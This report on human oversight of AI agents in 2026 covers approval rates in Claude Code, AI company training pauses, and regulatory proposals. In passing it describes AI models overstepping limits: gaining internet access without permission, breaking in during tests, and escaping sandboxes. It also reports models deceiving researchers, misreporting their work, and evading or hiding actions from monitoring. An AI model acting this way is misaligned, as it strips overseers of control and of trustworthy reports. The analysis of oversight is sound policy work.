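Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip, and people now contribute little beyond preparing the openings. A supervisor can therefore become a source of errors. Gwern expects the same in other fields, because people who rely on a machine lose the skill needed to check it.

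In chess, people can soon tell from thousands of games whether a human helps an AI play better. A hospital may not know for years whether its doctors improve on an AI's recommendations, and it has good reason to keep the doctors involved until it does.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs fewer patients than one whose size is fixed in advance. An AI can likewise learn more from the same amount of computation if it chooses which examples to study, looks things up and decides how long to think. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool at any task.

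This part of the argument treats different kinds of action alike. Choosing which example to study next doesn't give an AI money or access to anyone's computer, so a company could build one that directs its own learning but needs permission to spend money. Language models also got much of their ability from predicting text, which involves no action in the world. Gwern's claim is more accurate for their later training on tasks such as programming. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, even if its engineers don't want it to.

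### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Liability, accountability and the demand for reliable work can all favour human supervision of AI. An owner cares about the cost of an AI's failures as well as its average performance. Suppose a company's AI agent gets one payment in every thousand wrong, and each mistake costs £10,000. The average loss is £10 per payment, so paying someone £5 to check each one is worthwhile if the checker catches more than half the mistakes. The company may also need an employee who can explain a decision to a customer or a court.

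If the agent becomes ten times more reliable, however, the average loss falls to £1, and the £5 check costs more than the loss it is meant to prevent. Liability is also least effective against the largest disasters. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent an accident that would cost society a thousand times as much. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

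In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI does not have to develop towards full automation. They think researchers put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into helping them, because of economic incentives and the culture of computer science. They propose "white box" agents, which would show their sources, assumptions and methods so that a person could step in halfway through a job. Programming already works somewhat like this, because AI learned from public code that people can read and change. Unger and Narayanan suggest that if open-source software had never existed, companies might have trained AI to produce finished programs that no programmer could read.

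Doing the same for law or medicine would require step-by-step records of how professionals work, few of which are public. Companies are racing to collect them, often in order to automate the jobs. Unger and Narayanan want the market to change the direction of research, and say that a small but growing number of businesses now agree with them after disappointing attempts at automation. If people and AI produce better results together, competition will favour collaboration. But if full automation is cheaper and good enough, a strategy that relies on customers will run into the problem Gwern described.

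### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

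The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it came partly from growing trust. The company concluded that its models could handle more independence than people were giving them.

Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which is worrying if the complex tasks are also the more dangerous ones. These figures are rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the work afterwards.

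People may also approve requests without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the actions they were asked about. Most of these were probably harmless, so the company tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and, once in each session, replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

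In August 2026, Anthropic made the checker the default for its individual and team customers, and in October it announced that it would extend the checker to most of its apps. The company has a commercial interest in letting agents run for longer. The testers were not protecting their own files, which may have made them careless, but this does not easily explain why they got worse during a session, since they had equally little at stake throughout. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that endless requests for approval make people inattentive, but notes that the checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

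The total danger also depends on how much work people give the agents. In the experiment, people let through 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, and the checker let through 110. If people ran agents about eight times as much because they had the checker, and the share of commands that were dangerous stayed the same, about as many dangerous commands would get through as when people did the checking.

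People pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual actions. Someone who reads the plan and leaves the commands to a checker may therefore have more control than someone who approves every command without looking. Agents can decide small steps on their own and still follow people's directions, as long as people keep reading the plans.

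### When AI companies stopped

Developers face a harder choice than users when a new model looks dangerous, because they can lose their lead if they stop. OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or models several times in 2026.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, summer | The Hugging Face attack and evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Over; largest run restarted on 28 August |
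| Anthropic pauses some training environments, summer | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks | Temporary measure |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A model gained internet access without permission | 11 days | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | Never released | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
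| Anthropic delays its next model, November | A decision to raise safety standards, with no incident | At least six weeks | Training due to start in January |

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and product work continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

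OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the largest run on 28 August, after introducing new safety requirements, but held back some smaller experiments. By then it had concluded that Astra reached the critical level, and it released the model in September with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities. The new safeguards also have a continuing cost, since OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A company under pressure could save money every day by monitoring less, so whether it keeps monitoring may be a better test of its commitment than a two-week pause.

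OpenAI's second pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training without internet access. Separately, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw the two groups found that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified this.

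OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in tests the model exceeded its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation for cancelling the model, which was that it fell short at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what it had done.

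GPT-6.1's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later. Its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it did about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, then released a model that was in one respect less candid than the one customers already had. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, so this does not show that OpenAI abandoned its standard, but it suggests that the standard left room for judgement.

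### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Its safety policy now includes goals with target dates, and the company has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal method that could get round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as hundreds of outside testers combined. The company set itself a deadline of January 2027 and finished in October. That work is useful, but missing a target date does not in itself oblige a company to pause development.

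Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model anyway. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems. Amodei said that no incident, or suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

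Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry, where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Amodei. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests that investors did not mind. However, one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

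These cases suggest that a company can stop despite competition, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a problem that takes years to solve. The two training pauses that OpenAI ended were short, and OpenAI decided when it had done enough to resume. Neither company has yet had to choose between releasing a model it considered unsafe and letting a competitor move far ahead permanently.

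### Laws, promises and requests

A law could take the decision to restart away from the company. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their developers, fine the developers, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it may offer less protection against a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories. Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its safety rules, but somebody else still needs the power to make the company stop.

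In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised President Trump that they would maintain internal controls and use outside auditors. The promise is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could still be useful if auditors publish what they find, because a company has more to lose by breaking a public promise. But a company that found the promise too burdensome could withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its pledge.

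Governments sometimes influence companies without using any law. In the spring of 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because it was worried about hackers and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and no published threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but refusing would have damaged its relationship with the government. Such a request can take effect within days, which helps in an emergency, but another administration might ask for something quite different. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed a more formal power, an AI "kill switch" (Platformer, *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*).

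### Whether governments should impose limits

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against drastic government control in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

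Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed through treaties, inspections and sometimes force. That effort was expensive, but it could work because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, since its basic methods are public and rivals can match a leading model within months. To stop a dangerous ability from spreading, a government might have to ban downloadable models, then restrict paid access to others, and eventually control research. They recall that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid many of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

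Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society harder to damage. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders better, and governments could help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. These measures would work whether or not an attacker had used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also say restricting access to advanced models might help briefly, by giving defenders time to prepare.

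They acknowledge that their plan has a serious practical weakness. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the American government as bad at all this. Their answer is to improve ordinary policymaking, which would be valuable in any case, but hospitals would remain poorly defended in the meantime.

Calls for mandatory limits now come from inside the industry as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that how dangerous AI becomes depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wants a law that requires companies to assess the risks before they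 train a new leading model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training as well as release.

Amodei also wants limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. A company that waits alone falls two weeks behind its rivals, but a law could remove that disadvantage by making them all wait. Amodei has a commercial interest in the details of such a law, since a large company can afford tests and auditors that might ruin a small one.

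The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what restrictions can achieve. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones, so a purely American limit could not hold the technology back for long. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should use those months to strengthen defences against misuse, because the dangerous ability will spread anyway. The months could help more with loss of control, because a developer could use them to learn how to train or contain its next model before running it, and other developers might adopt the same methods.

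Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay about misuse, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Their objection that restrictions punish the wrong party is strong when a criminal misuses a company's model, but much weaker when the company's own agents break into someone else's computers. A law requiring developers to show that they can contain their agents would be fairly ordinary by the essay's criteria, because such break-ins have already happened, the developer is responsible for them, and a legislature would have approved the law. Blocking a model because it might one day cause extinction would still be precautionary and would need a stronger justification.

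Such a law would have to specify what evidence is enough for training to resume. When OpenAI restarted in October, it said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A regulator would have to decide whether to accept that, knowing that the tests could reveal only the routes the testing agents had found.
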